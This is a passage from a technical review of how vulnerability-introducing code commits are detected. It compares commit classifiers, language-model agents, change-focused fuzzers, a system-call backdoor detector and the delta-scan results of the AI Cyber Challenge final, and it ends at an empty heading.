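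But the classifiers also got worse at telling vulnerable commits from safe ones, as the study's ROC-AUC scores show. ROC-AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen vulnerable commit a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing scores 0.5 and the ratio of vulnerable to safe commits has no effect. When the researchers tested classifiers trained only on introducing and fixing commits on all commits, the average ROC-AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.68 on FFmpeg and from 0.85 to 0.68 on Linux. If the rarity of vulnerable commits were the only problem, the average would have stayed the same. Apparently the classifiers were much better at telling vulnerable commits from fixes than from ordinary work.

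Training on all commits helped somewhat on FFmpeg, where the average ROC-AUC rose to 0.74. On Linux, it led two of the neural networks to label every commit safe, because there were over 200 safe commits for every vulnerable one. One of these networks was JITFine, which had been the best classifier on FFmpeg when the test set contained only commits that introduced or fixed a vulnerability.

Reading the code seems to have helped little. TLEL, a set of decision trees, uses 14 facts about each commit, such as its size, how many files it touches and how experienced its author is. It doesn't take the code as input, yet it had the second-highest PR-AUC on Linux and the highest ROC-AUC. The only classifier with a higher PR-AUC, SimCom, combines the same 14 facts with a neural network that processes the diff and the commit message. These classifiers had probably learned that large changes by newcomers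 are risky, which is true but doesn't help locate a specific bug such as the missing check in `read_name`.

### Rebalancing the training data

When one class is rare, a common remedy is to change what the classifier sees in training. The researchers tried five such methods:

- Random undersampling discards safe commits until the two classes are the same size.
- One-sided selection also discards safe commits, but tries to pick redundant or misleading ones.
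- Random oversampling duplicates vulnerable commits.
- SMOTE generates artificial vulnerable examples that resemble the real ones.
- Focal loss makes the classifier pay less attention to examples that it already gets right.

Undersampling was the only one of the five methods that made much difference. It raised the average PR-AUC from 0.092 to 0.114 on FFmpeg and from 0.016 to 0.062 on Linux. Nearly all of the Linux gain came from VCCFinder and the two neural networks that had been labeling every commit safe. One of those networks, DeepJIT, went from 0.005 to 0.160, by far the highest Linux score in the study. The study describes all five methods as ineffective, which seems a little harsh on undersampling. Its benefits were inconsistent, though, as the study says, and it did almost nothing for the classifiers that relied on the 14 facts alone.

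Oversampling slightly lowered the average on FFmpeg. One-sided selection and SMOTE changed it by no more than 0.002, and focal loss worsened both classifiers that used it. This is not very surprising, because although rebalancing can stop a classifier from ignoring the rare class, programmers will still submit hundreds of safe commits for each vulnerable one, and the classifier needs some way to tell them apart.

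The scores may be too low in one respect, because some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. The researchers treated a commit as safe if nobody had linked it to a vulnerability by September 2024. With a mean lifetime of 1,733 days for kernel vulnerabilities, the exponential formula from earlier implies that people would have fixed only about a fifth of those introduced a year before that date. The researchers argue that a few mislabelled commits can't matter much when safe commits are so numerous. I think they can, because the Linux test set had 922 vulnerable commits and about 157,000 supposedly safe ones. If only 1% of the latter had introduced an undiscovered flaw, well over half of the truly vulnerable commits would carry the wrong label.

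### Language models and the same function twice

A language model can read code and explain what it does, so it might do better than a classifier that counts lines and authors. Yildiz and colleagues tested this in 2025 with JITVUL, a benchmark built from 879 known vulnerabilities of 91 types. For each vulnerability, the model classified two versions of the same function as vulnerable or not, in separate trials. One version came from the commit that the researchers had labelled as introducing the flaw, and the other came from the commit that fixed it.

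Testing models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions exposes those that label code vulnerable only because it looks dangerous. The two versions of `read_name` are nearly identical, and both copy network data into a fixed array. A model that labels every such function vulnerable will be right about the vulnerable version but will also flag the repaired one. Yildiz and colleagues therefore measured pairwise accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model labels both versions correctly.

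They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in three setups. In the first, the model saw only the function. In the second, it also saw up to five callers and five called functions, chosen because their text resembled the function's. In the third, the model worked as an agent that could ask for callers, called functions and definitions as needed. They combined each setup with several styles of prompt, some including worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

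The best pairwise accuracy was 20%, by GPT-4o-mini as an agent with worked examples. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right, but that comparison is slightly unfair because the two versions are so alike that a model may naturally give both the same answer, which scores zero. Precision provides another check. Yildiz and colleagues report that it was around 50% for every method, on a set where half the functions were vulnerable. The models therefore flagged about as many repaired functions as vulnerable ones, so they must have got about as many pairs exactly backwards as exactly right, and had almost no ability to tell the versions apart.

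The usual summary score, F1, combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high. GPT-4o with the simplest prompt had an F1 of 66% but a pairwise accuracy of 1%, because it labeled nearly everything vulnerable. On a test set where half the samples are vulnerable, a program that always answers "vulnerable" has an F1 of 67%, which is higher than any score in the study.

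The agents were better than the simpler set-ups at giving different answers for the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function, but their analysis was erratic. With the basic prompt, the GPT-4o-mini agent called its tools an average of 5.9 times for one version and 1.8 times for the other. The models also tended to miss the cause of the flaw in the vulnerable version, then focus on the check added in the repaired version and report problems that didn't exist.

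Unlike a delta scan, JITVUL didn't give the models the diff. They received a whole function, almost 700 lines long on average, with no indication of what had changed. For `read_name`, a diff would show the deleted check, while the function alone just contains a copy with no check before it. The results therefore probably understate what the same models could have done with the diff. But half of JITVUL's functions are vulnerable, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a model would raise over a month of ordinary commits.

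### A pipeline of agents

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents*, did give their models the diff, along with the commit message and the surrounding file. Their system, VIC-RAgent, divides the work among several agents, all running on the same language model:

1. One agent summarises how the changed code fits into the file, and another summarises what the author meant to do.
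2. An inspector lists anything suspicious in six categories, such as memory safety and authentication. At this stage, it may include weak candidates.
3. The inspector re-examines each candidate. If a sufficiently similar commit is in a database of earlier cases, it also sees the report on that commit.
4. The inspector makes a final, more cautious check, and the system flags the commit if at least one candidate survives.

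Comparing the author's intention with the code can reveal suspicious changes. If the message for the `read_name` commit were "Add debug logging", the deletion of a length check would stand out, because adding a log message doesn't require deleting a check.

Chen and colleagues compared the system with three simpler ones: a direct question to the model, a prompt asking it to reason step by step, and CodeAgent, an existing system of code-review agents. These are the F1 scores:

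| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 16% | 11% | 41% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11% | 24% | 31% |
| CodeAgent | 33% | 49% | 55% |
| VIC-RAgent | 57% | 60% | 66% |

The test set contained 106 vulnerability-introducing commits, 135 vulnerability-fixing commits and no ordinary ones. Always answering "vulnerable" would give an F1 of 61% on this set, and VIC-RAgent beat that score with only one of the three models.

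However, F1 is a poor measure here, and VIC-RAgent had some ability to distinguish vulnerable commits from fixes. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it flagged 51 of the 106 vulnerable commits (48%) and 22 of the 135 fixes (16%). If it raised false alarms at the same rate on ordinary commits, its precision would be about 15% at FFmpeg's ratio of vulnerable to ordinary commits and 1.3% at the kernel's.

The ranking of the methods might also change. Step-by-step reasoning with DeepSeek-V3.2 came last in its column because it caught only 6% of the vulnerable commits, but its precision of 86% implies that it raised just one false alarm. At the kernel's ratio, its precision would be about 3.4%, more than twice VIC-RAgent's. One false alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from, so this only illustrates how a balanced test set favors systems that raise many alarms.

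When Chen and colleagues removed the final check, F1 rose from 57% to 62% because the system caught nine more vulnerable commits while raising eight more false alarms. At the kernel's ratio, each additional catch would bring about 150 more false alarms. Chen and colleagues kept the check to reduce unnecessary alerts, which looks like the right choice at that ratio even though it lowered their F1.

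The false-alarm rate on fixes may not be the same as the rate on ordinary commits. Fixes change code that was vulnerable until then, and they are full of the length checks and pointer handling that lead a model to report a vulnerability. Most ordinary commits have less of both, so a language model might well raise fewer false alarms on them. The trained classifiers raised more false alarms on ordinary commits than on fixes, because they had learned what fixes look like. Neither Yildiz and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included ordinary commits, so their results can't show how often language models raise false alarms on them.

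Two other choices probably inflated VIC-RAgent's results. Chen and colleagues dropped commits that were too long for the model or made the system fail, which helped shrink the set from 360 to 241. During the test, they also used the correct labels to remove false alarms from the database of earlier cases. A team scanning new commits would not have those labels, although its developers could remove alarms they had investigated and rejected.

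### Whether the models had already seen the fixes

A language model's training data could include information about the vulnerabilities it is tested on, such as the fix, the public advisory, or a later commit whose "Fixes:" line identifies the commit that introduced the vulnerability. Success on the test would then partly reflect memory, which doesn't help with newly written commits.

DeepSeek-V3.2 may have seen the commits in the main VIC-RAgent test during training, because they come from a dataset that *V-SZZ* (Bao, Xia and colleagues, 2022) published years before the model's release. JITVUL's vulnerabilities were also public, and Yildiz and colleagues did not select them by date. Still, the scores were low, so memory doesn't seem to have helped much. When asked directly, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught only 9% of the vulnerable commits, and the models tested on JITVUL could hardly distinguish vulnerable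 code from its fixed version.

Chen and colleagues ran a second test on 20 commits linked to 11 vulnerabilities that became public between March 2025 and March 2026, most of them after November 2025. VIC-RAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2 caught six of the 11 vulnerable commits and wrongly flagged three of the nine fixes. Its F1 was 60%, about the same as before. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few commits, catching one more or one fewer would have changed recall by nine percentage points.

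The trained classifiers had a different kind of advance knowledge, which came from their training labels. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* split the commits by date, so no classifier trained on commits from the test period, but it labeled the training commits using fixes made at any time up to September 2024. A team training the same classifier at the date of the split would not have known about many of the vulnerabilities and would have labeled the commits that introduced them as safe.

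None of these tests used a frontier model from 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the poor scores are weak evidence about what current models can do. The language-model tests also lacked ordinary commits, which would be a problem with any model.

A realistic test would not be very expensive to run. *VulGuard* (Nguyen, Tran-Duc and colleagues, 2025) provides software for collecting and labelling the commits, and extracting the data for the whole Linux kernel took about 12 hours. VIC-RAgent costs about five cents per commit with DeepSeek-V3.2, so scanning the roughly 158,000 commits in the Linux test set would cost about $7,700. Checking the results would be much harder. If the system flagged 16% of the safe commits, someone would have to review more than 25,000 alarms to separate the false ones from vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed.

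## How do fuzzers concentrate on changed code, and what do they find?

A fuzzer's alarms are easier to check because each comes with a proof of vulnerability. Developers fuzzed recent changes before language models could usefully review them, so fuzzing is the baseline for the newer systems.

Much of the evidence comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run for open-source projects since 2016. A project's developers write the harnesses. OSS-Fuzz then builds the latest version, once a day by default, fuzzes it and reports what it finds. It covered 1,320 projects by August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026).

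### Four in five bugs

In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) examined about 23,000 bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz and classified 77% of them as regressions, meaning bugs that a later change introduced into existing code.

OSS-Fuzz dates a bug by running the program, whereas SZZ traces lines back from the fix. Once OSS-Fuzz has an input that causes a crash, it looks for an older version that the same input doesn't crash. It then uses bisection, which means testing the version halfway between the two and repeatedly halving the interval until only a short range of commits is left. Searching 1,000 versions takes about ten rebuilds. Bisection doesn't need a fix, so it also works for bugs whose fix only added lines.

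However, bisection finds the commit where the input first caused a crash, which may be later than the commit that introduced the mistake. If `read_name` had lacked its check since 2019 but nothing called it until 2023, bisection would pick the commit that added the call. A new harness could have a similar effect, because older versions have no way to run the input.

Zhu and Böhme counted a bug as a regression if they could identify the commit that introduced it, no matter how old the bug was. A bug that entered a project in 2018 could count even if OSS-Fuzz only found it in 2020.

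### Running out of old bugs

The share of regressions depended heavily on how long OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing a project. It was 20% for the first bug reported and 92% after a few hundred reports. Over the same period, the pace of reports dropped from two or three a day to three or four a week. Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges by the shares gives a rough picture:

| Stage | Reports per week | Regressions | Older bugs |
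|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the project joins | 17.5 | 3.5 | 14 |
| After a few hundred reports | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The number of regressions per week hardly changes, but their share rises because OSS-Fuzz runs out of older bugs that it can find. The 77% is an average over projects at different stages, so a sample with more newly added projects would have given a lower figure.

The 20% is also an unreliable estimate of the share of bugs that are new. When a project has just joined OSS-Fuzz, developers have had little time to introduce a bug that OSS-Fuzz could date, so nearly every bug will look old. Both percentages reflect the age of the fuzzing campaign more than the code.

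OSS-Fuzz can clear out only the old bugs that its harnesses reach and that it recognises as failures. A language model that looks for missing permission checks would start with old flaws that fuzzers haven't found, and it might find many of those first, much as OSS-Fuzz did with crashes. The 77% figure therefore supports aiming fuzzers at recent changes in a project that has been fuzzed for years, but it is weak evidence that a new kind of tool should ignore the old code.

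Other researchers have not always kept this distinction. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) applies the 77% figure to bugs found after the initial burst, although it covers all bugs. *Critical Code Guided Directed Greybox Fuzzing for Commits* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the figure as a reason to test commits and adds that new code is more likely to introduce vulnerabilities.

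*SyzRisk* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar statistic for the Linux kernel, based on bugs found by syzbot, a service that fuzzes the kernel continuously. In 2021 and 2022, nearly 75% of the new bugs came from commits less than a year old, while the lines added in a year amounted to about 20% of the code. On those figures, a line from the past year yielded about 12 times as many bugs as an older line. This ratio is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that unchanged code is unlikely to have bugs, because syzbot had already been fuzzing that code for years and the ratio covers only the bugs left for it to find. The lifetimes of known vulnerabilities pointed to a much smaller difference in density between new and old code.

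### Five days or 324 days

Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, studied 23,907 bugs from 316 projects, probably including most of those that Zhu and Böhme counted. The median time from introduction to detection was five days. Ding and Le Goues dated each bug's introduction to the end of its bisection range. For example, the range for an integer overflow in binutils, a set of programming tools, ended on 19 December 2019, and OSS-Fuzz reported the bug 22 days later. They describe the median as the time to find an identified regression, so it doesn't measure the age of bugs that were already there when fuzzing began.

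*What Happens When We Fuzz?* used the SZZ algorithm to trace 8,114 bugs from their fixes back to the commits that introduced them, and found that 47% were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report. The median time from introduction to fix was 324 days, though developers typically fixed a bug within two days of the report.

The different dating methods probably explain much of the gap, because SZZ can date a bug too early and bisection can date it too late. The samples also differ, since *What Happens When We Fuzz?* could trace fewer than a fifth of the 44,102 reports it started with. The true share of bugs introduced after fuzzing began may well be between 53% and 77%.

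Most of these bugs aren't serious vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz labelled 21% of the bugs in the later study as security-related. In the earlier study, 52% were of types that mainly make a program crash, hang or run out of memory, and only 2% were writes past the end of a buffer, like the one in `read_name`.

### Giving changed code more weight

Zhu and Böhme's fuzzer, AFLChurn, runs on the current version of a program and gives more effort to inputs that reach recently or frequently changed code. They considered it impractical to fuzz every commit sufficiently. The kernel, for example, accepted an average of 219 commits a day in 2022, and fuzzing each one for five days on its own machine would keep about 1,100 machines busy.

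An ordinary fuzzer keeps a collection of useful inputs and decides how many mutated copies to make of each. AFLChurn adjusts that number using the project's Git history. As Lee and colleagues describe the formula, a function that programmers have changed f times, most recently t days ago, has the weight

weight = (1 / t) × log(f)

An input's weight is the average weight of the functions it runs. The fuzzer's documentation, *AFLChurn* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021), describes the same idea for basic blocks, which are short stretches of code without branches. Every block is a potential target, but some have more weight than others.

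The deletion of the length check in June 2023 was the second commit to `read_name`. Using natural logarithms, the function's weight would be 0.69 the next day and 0.023 a month after the deletion. When someone renamed a variable in January 2024, the weight would jump to 1.10, higher than after the commit that introduced the flaw. The higher weight would still help, because the flaw was still there, but the same renaming would also raise the weight of every harmless function it touched. If the formula is applied literally, a new function with only one commit has zero weight, since log(1) is zero, so AFLChurn would not favour it until someone changed it again.

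AFLChurn also learns which bytes of an input tend to produce interesting inputs when mutated, and it mutates those bytes more often. For `read_name`, these might be the bytes that hold the name's length.

Zhu and Böhme tested the approach on 20 bugs in 15 open-source C programs, using more than three years of processor time, and reported that it was efficient. Twenty bugs is a small sample, and the approach seems to work less well on very large projects. Lee and colleagues calculated weights for a year of kernel commits, using a version of the formula in which weight declines more slowly with age. The bug-causing commits were weighted only 8% higher than the median harmless commit. About 526,000 lines of the kernel change every month, so favoring recent changes does little to narrow the search.

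SyzRisk, the fuzzer that Lee and colleagues built, also considers what kind of change a programmer made. They examined 146 bug-causing changes and wrote 23 patterns, such as changing a field in a data structure or adding a jump to cleanup code. The risk of a pattern c is

R(c) = P(c in a bug-causing change) / P(c in a harmless change)

If a pattern appears in 30% of bug-causing changes and 10% of harmless ones, its risk is 3. A change that also matches a pattern with a risk of 2 has a combined risk of 6. Multiplying the risks assumes that the patterns occur independently, which is only roughly true. Still, the method emphasised bug-causing commits 3.6 times as strongly as the formula based on age and frequency. Lee and colleagues report that it exposed bugs 61% faster than Syzkaller on version 6.0 of the kernel.

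### Aiming at particular lines

A directed fuzzer concentrates on locations the user specifies. It typically calculates how far each part of the program is from the target and makes more mutated copies of the inputs that come closest. To test a commit, the user can make the changed lines the targets. AFLRun is one directed fuzzer that can target recent commits, and some teams in the AI Cyber Challenge also used directed fuzzing.

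Directed fuzzing is more selective than AFLChurn, which helps if the flaw is near the changed lines. But a large commit may contain hundreds of targets, some much easier to reach than others. The fuzzer then has to avoid spending all its time on the easy ones.

A fuzzer can also reach a changed line without triggering its flaw. The new debugging line in `read_name`, for example, causes no trouble when a message contains a ten-letter name. The fuzzer has to try a name of at least 64 bytes, which is easy. Other flaws need an unusual combination of values, or an earlier message that puts the program in a particular state.

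Many inputs never reach the target code, and running them wastes time. Kato and colleagues describe FuzzGuard, which predicts whether an input can reach the target and discards it if not. In tests on 45 real vulnerabilities, it was up to 17.1 times as fast as AFLGo, an earlier directed fuzzer, though the typical gain was presumably smaller.

### Ten minutes per commit

OSS-Fuzz also offers CIFuzz, which fuzzes a change when a programmer submits it, as part of continuous integration (the automatic builds and tests that many projects run on each change). CIFuzz builds the commit, fuzzes it for typically ten minutes, and records any crashes with the inputs that caused them (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026, *Not In My Git Yard*). At ten minutes per commit, even the kernel's 219 commits a day would take about 37 machine-hours, or two machines running for about 18 hours each.

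Ten minutes would very likely be enough to find the flaw in `read_name`, if the project had a harness that reached it and a saved message for the fuzzer to mutate. If the length field is two bytes, over 99.9% of its values are 64 or more, so almost any random change to the whole field would trigger the flaw.

Suppose the program copied the name only if a four-byte field matched a particular number. A fuzzer that ran 1,000 inputs a second could try 600,000 in ten minutes, and would have about a 0.014% chance of guessing the number. If the program compares all four bytes at once, the fuzzer can't find them one at a time as it could in the "HI!" example, though some fuzzers have methods for getting past such comparisons.

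The OSS-Fuzz data suggest which bugs a short run is likely to miss. Ding and Le Goues found these median times to detection:

| Type of bug | Median time to detection |
|---|---|
| Bugs so frequent that they obstruct further fuzzing | 0.6 days |
| Memory leaks | 1.8 days |
| Integer overflows | 12 days |
| Timeouts | 32 days |

These are calendar times on a shared service, so they don't measure the hours of fuzzing each bug required. But ten minutes is only 1/720 of the overall median of five days. Ding and Le Goues suggest five days as a fair budget for comparing fuzzers, and warn that even an hour may favour certain types of bugs. A developer can investigate any crash that a ten-minute run finds, but if the run finds nothing, the commit may still contain a bug that takes longer to reach.

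### When to fuzz for longer

Kato and colleagues built RAISE to predict which changes need extra fuzzing. It makes one prediction per project per day, because OSS-Fuzz normally builds each project daily. Each prediction combines features of the changed code, based on those in VCCFinder, with measurements from the regular fuzzing run. RAISE adds sessions to a project's normal fuzzing time only when the estimated risk is high.

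The data covered 15,210 project-days across 15 C and C++ projects. Someone introduced a vulnerability on 347 of those days (2.28%). When Kato and colleagues tested the classifier on projects it had not trained on, its ROC-AUC was 0.74, which matches the average for the commit classifiers trained on all of FFmpeg's commits. That level of accuracy would give a human reviewer many false alarms.

Here, however, a false alarm wastes only machine time. In a simulation with 968 vulnerabilities, the best strategy used about 92 extra fuzzing sessions for each vulnerability it detected, compared with about 172 for a simple rule that ignored the predictions. At an assumed three cents per core-hour, 92 sessions would cost about $66 even if each took 24 hours on one processor core. These savings are simulated and depend on how much extra fuzzing each vulnerability would really have needed.

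The most important feature was PatchCoverage, which appears to measure how much of the changed code the regular fuzzing reached. This may be partly because Kato and colleagues took their examples of vulnerabilities from a public database that automatically includes security bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, which can only find bugs in code it reaches. The classifier may therefore have learned to predict where fuzzing will succeed, as well as where programmers make mistakes. Predicting where fuzzing will succeed is what scheduling requires, but a low score would not show that a change is safe.

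### Detecting backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden function that gives access to anyone who knows how to trigger it. In 2011, attackers replaced the official release of the file-transfer server vsFTPd with a version that opened a remote shell with full control of the machine when a username contained ":)". An ordinary fuzzer could generate those two characters without detecting the backdoor, because opening a shell doesn't crash the program.

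Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily to detect such behaviour during a ten-minute fuzzing run. It monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program:

1. Lily runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier fuzzing and records which types of system calls each one triggers. These sets of calls define normal behaviour.
2. It fuzzes the new version and looks for an input that triggers a set of calls not on that list.
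3. It runs the same input on the old version. If the same unusual set of calls appears there, the change isn't responsible and Lily ignores it.
4. Otherwise, it raises an alarm and points to the changed lines most likely to be involved.

The first step reduces false alarms from ordinary new features. For example, if a commit makes the program write every request to a log file, the saved inputs will trigger those writes, so Lily will treat the writes as normal.

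Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily 20 times on each of 432 safe and 13 backdoored commits, and on each of 50 safe and 50 backdoored releases. It detected 90% of the backdoors in commits and 83% of those in releases. The false-alarm rate was 0.2% for commits and 4.3% for releases, where a diff can contain millions of lines. Very few real commits contain a backdoor, so nearly all alarms would be false. But at one alarm per 500 commits, even a project as busy as the kernel would get only about one every two days. For releases, Lily narrowed each report to fewer than a dozen lines.

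Some of the 13 backdoors were artificial, and attackers who know about Lily could design theirs to avoid it. Kokkonis and colleagues estimate that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, including the one on vsFTPd. Their list doesn't include the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library. That backdoor became active only when the remote-login program OpenSSH used the library, so fuzzing the library by itself would probably not have triggered it.

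Lily would probably also miss most accidental access-control flaws. If a commit deleted a permission check, an unauthorised request would trigger the same system calls as an authorised one, and Lily would already have recorded those calls as normal.

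## What did the delta tasks of the AI Cyber Challenge show?

The AI Cyber Challenge gave the same automatic systems both delta scans and full scans under almost the same rules, so its 2025 final is a rare chance to see how much a diff helps. Most of the systems combined fuzzers with language models, so the results also give some idea of what the models added.

Seven of the 42 semifinal teams reached the final. Each had built a cyber reasoning system, DARPA's name for a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The final ran for about 143 hours, during which the organisers sent out tasks in seven batches and the teams could not touch their systems. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

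### Tasks, flaws and points

Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored tasks, 32 delta scans and 16 full scans, on 24 open-source projects written in C or Java. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 30 in the delta tasks and 33 in the full scans. They wrote most of the flaws by hand to imitate past vulnerabilities, so that the flaws would not be in the language models' training data.

Every scored task in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) came with ready-made harnesses. Under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a flaw counted as a vulnerability only if an input to one of these harnesses could crash the program. According to lkmidas, crashes included timeouts, running out of memory, and errors caught by sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program and stop it when it does something forbidden, such as writing past the end of an array. A deleted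 permission check would not count unless it led to such a crash.

In a delta task, the system had to find flaws that the diff had "explicitly introduced or revealed", meaning that an input could crash the program after the change but not before. The faulty line could be older than the diff. In DARPA's example, the diff changes a configuration setting, which enables faulty code that the program had never run. A system that read only the changed lines would find a new setting value and nothing obviously wrong.

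The organisers allowed 12 hours for a full scan and six for a delta scan. A proof of vulnerability was worth up to two points and a patch up to six, but both lost value with time:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed))

A proof submitted after three hours therefore earned 1.5 points in a delta task and 1.75 in a full scan.

Wrong submissions cost surprisingly little. If r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its score for the task by

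1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points. One that was wrong 60% of the time lost 13%.

### How many of the diffs held a flaw

The diffs with planted flaws had 163 to 1,407 changed lines. The largest project, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines, so a diff of that size would narrow the search by a factor of about 3,500 to 30,000.

Eight of the 32 delta tasks had no planted flaw and served only as places to look for zero-days, which leaves 24 with at least one planted flaw. Zhang and colleagues' sentence about the eight could also mean eight of all 48 tasks, but their figures for individual projects rule that out. Seven full scans were of projects with no planted flaws. At least three delta tasks had none either: the image library libavif had two delta tasks but only one flaw, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP had three tasks and two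 flaws, and a diff of over a million lines in the network library Mongoose had no flaws. That makes at least ten tasks without a planted flaw, which is more than eight.

So three-quarters of the diffs contained a planted flaw, compared with about one in 218 commits in the Linux data described earlier. The diffs with a planted flaw were also all smaller than those without one. They had at most 1,407 changed lines, while the others had at least about 3,200. A program that flagged every diff under 2,000 lines would have classified all 32 correctly without reading any code.

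There is no sign that any team exploited this, and doing so would have earned no points, because a system had to produce an input that crashed the program. But anyone who reuses these tasks to test whether a model can tell dangerous commits from harmless ones should first add some short harmless diffs.

### What the systems did with a diff

Most of the systems used the same methods in both modes. In delta tasks, they narrowed the search in various ways to the diff and related code.

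BugBuster, built by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzing to find flaws. It used language models for supporting jobs such as writing sample inputs and patches. lkmidas, who helped to build it, describes how it handled a delta task, roughly as follows:

1. BugBuster identifies the functions that appear in the diff.
2. A static analysis tool traces the chains of calls that lead from the harness to those functions.
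3. Directed fuzzers add their tracking code along those chains, so that they can tell when an input gets closer to a changed function.
4. Ordinary fuzzers, which BugBuster also uses in full scans, run at the same time.

For the `read_name` diff, the target would be `read_name`, and the chain might run from the harness through the function that unpacks messages. The tracing was fragile. In a practice round, one diff contained code in the newest version of C, which the tool could not compile, so the team had to switch to a newer compiler and invent another way to work out which functions call which.

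RoboDuck, built by the security company Theori, relied more on language models. Its agents listed suspected bugs, ranked them, and tried to write an input that triggered each one. In delta tasks, Theori ran two agents in parallel on the diff. One read the complete diff, while the other read a version limited to the files that the compiler used. Zhang and colleagues explain that this widened the search from the changed lines to all the code those lines affected.

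Running both agents makes sense under DARPA's eligibility rule. The shorter version focuses the model on code that can crash, but it may omit a configuration file in which a changed setting could make an old flaw reachable.

FuzzingBrain, a system built by an academic team, had 12 strategies for full scans and eight separate ones for delta scans. Each strategy was a standalone script, and language models generated over 90% of the system's code.

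A diff reduced the amount of code to read, but the systems still had to build the whole program before they could run anything. Building Wireshark took about eight minutes and produced 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, over 20 gigabytes in total. Some systems ran out of disk space or memory. For a project like this, a delta scan that proves its findings by running the program has an overhead that doesn't depend on the length of the diff.

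### Who found the most

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so older accounts may give a lower percentage.

Zhang and colleagues report each system's submission counts and accuracy rates, which together give the number of flaws, including zero-days, that the system proved.

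| Team | System | Flaws proved | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 43 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 28 | 219.4 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 34 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 28 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 28 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 41 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 1 | 9.6 |

The final scores are a poor measure of skill at finding flaws, because patches were worth three times as many points as proofs. BugBuster came sixth but proved almost as many flaws as the winner. It lost most of the points it could have earned from patches because of a bug in the component that submitted them.

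Reliability also mattered a great deal, so differences between the systems partly reflect how long each one kept running. Buttercup and RoboDuck were close to the lead early on, but Buttercup stopped working after the third batch of tasks and RoboDuck after the fourth. Lacrosse produced over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw and then crashed.

The competition's cost figures don't show whether delta scans were cheaper than full scans, because they don't separate the two modes. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the seven teams total about $355,000, or about $960 per team per task over 53 tasks, including five unscored ones. The two calculations must define a task or its cost differently.

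### What ordinary fuzzing could find

Finding a planted flaw is weak evidence of what language models contribute if a standard fuzzer would have found it too. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, in which many copies of a fuzzer share their useful inputs, on all 63 flaws. They gave it 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs succeeded. They ran it only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, whereas a competing system had to divide its time among as many as 55 harnesses per project without information about which ones could.

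Under these favourable conditions, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%). It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Many of the Java programs take structured inputs, such as XML documents, which random changes tend to break. The sample inputs supplied for Java were also worse, and many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

The organisers mostly planted easy flaws that a fuzzer could find in three C projects (Wireshark, the system manager systemd and the proxy shadowsocks-libev), because they wanted to use these projects to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied only standard techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

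The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Since they found 54 altogether, they must have found 32 of the 34 that the fuzzer could find. Language models were probably the main reason the systems found the other 22. Nearly every system used parallel fuzzing, and few added other improvements that did not involve a model. FuzzingBrain used only parallel fuzzing and language models, and it found several of the 22.

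Many of these flaws were hard to trigger because the input had to have a particular form. One in the download tool curl required messages in which a type and a length precede each piece of data. Others required input that matched a regular expression, was URL-encoded or was compressed. If a fuzzer changes random bytes in a compressed file, the file will usually fail to decompress and never reach the faulty code. A language model can write a short script that creates the harmful data and then compresses it.

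At least two of the 22 were probably easier to notice than a real vulnerability. Two delta tasks, one in curl and one in Commons Compress (a Java library for compressed files), contained planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues describe as backdoors labelled with a "flag" string, in the style of hacking contests. Such a label in a diff of a few hundred lines would give a model a strong hint about where to look, although the model would still have to find an input that reached the backdoor.

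Neither the fuzzer nor any of the seven systems succeeded on two curl flaws in the delta tasks. Reaching these flaws required exact calculations, including AES encryption followed by Base64 encoding, and the models tended to make up the results instead of computing them. The diff doesn't help much with this problem, but a model could probably avoid it by using a program to do the encryption. The competition used models from mid-2025, so these two failures are weak evidence about current models.

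### Did directed fuzzing help?

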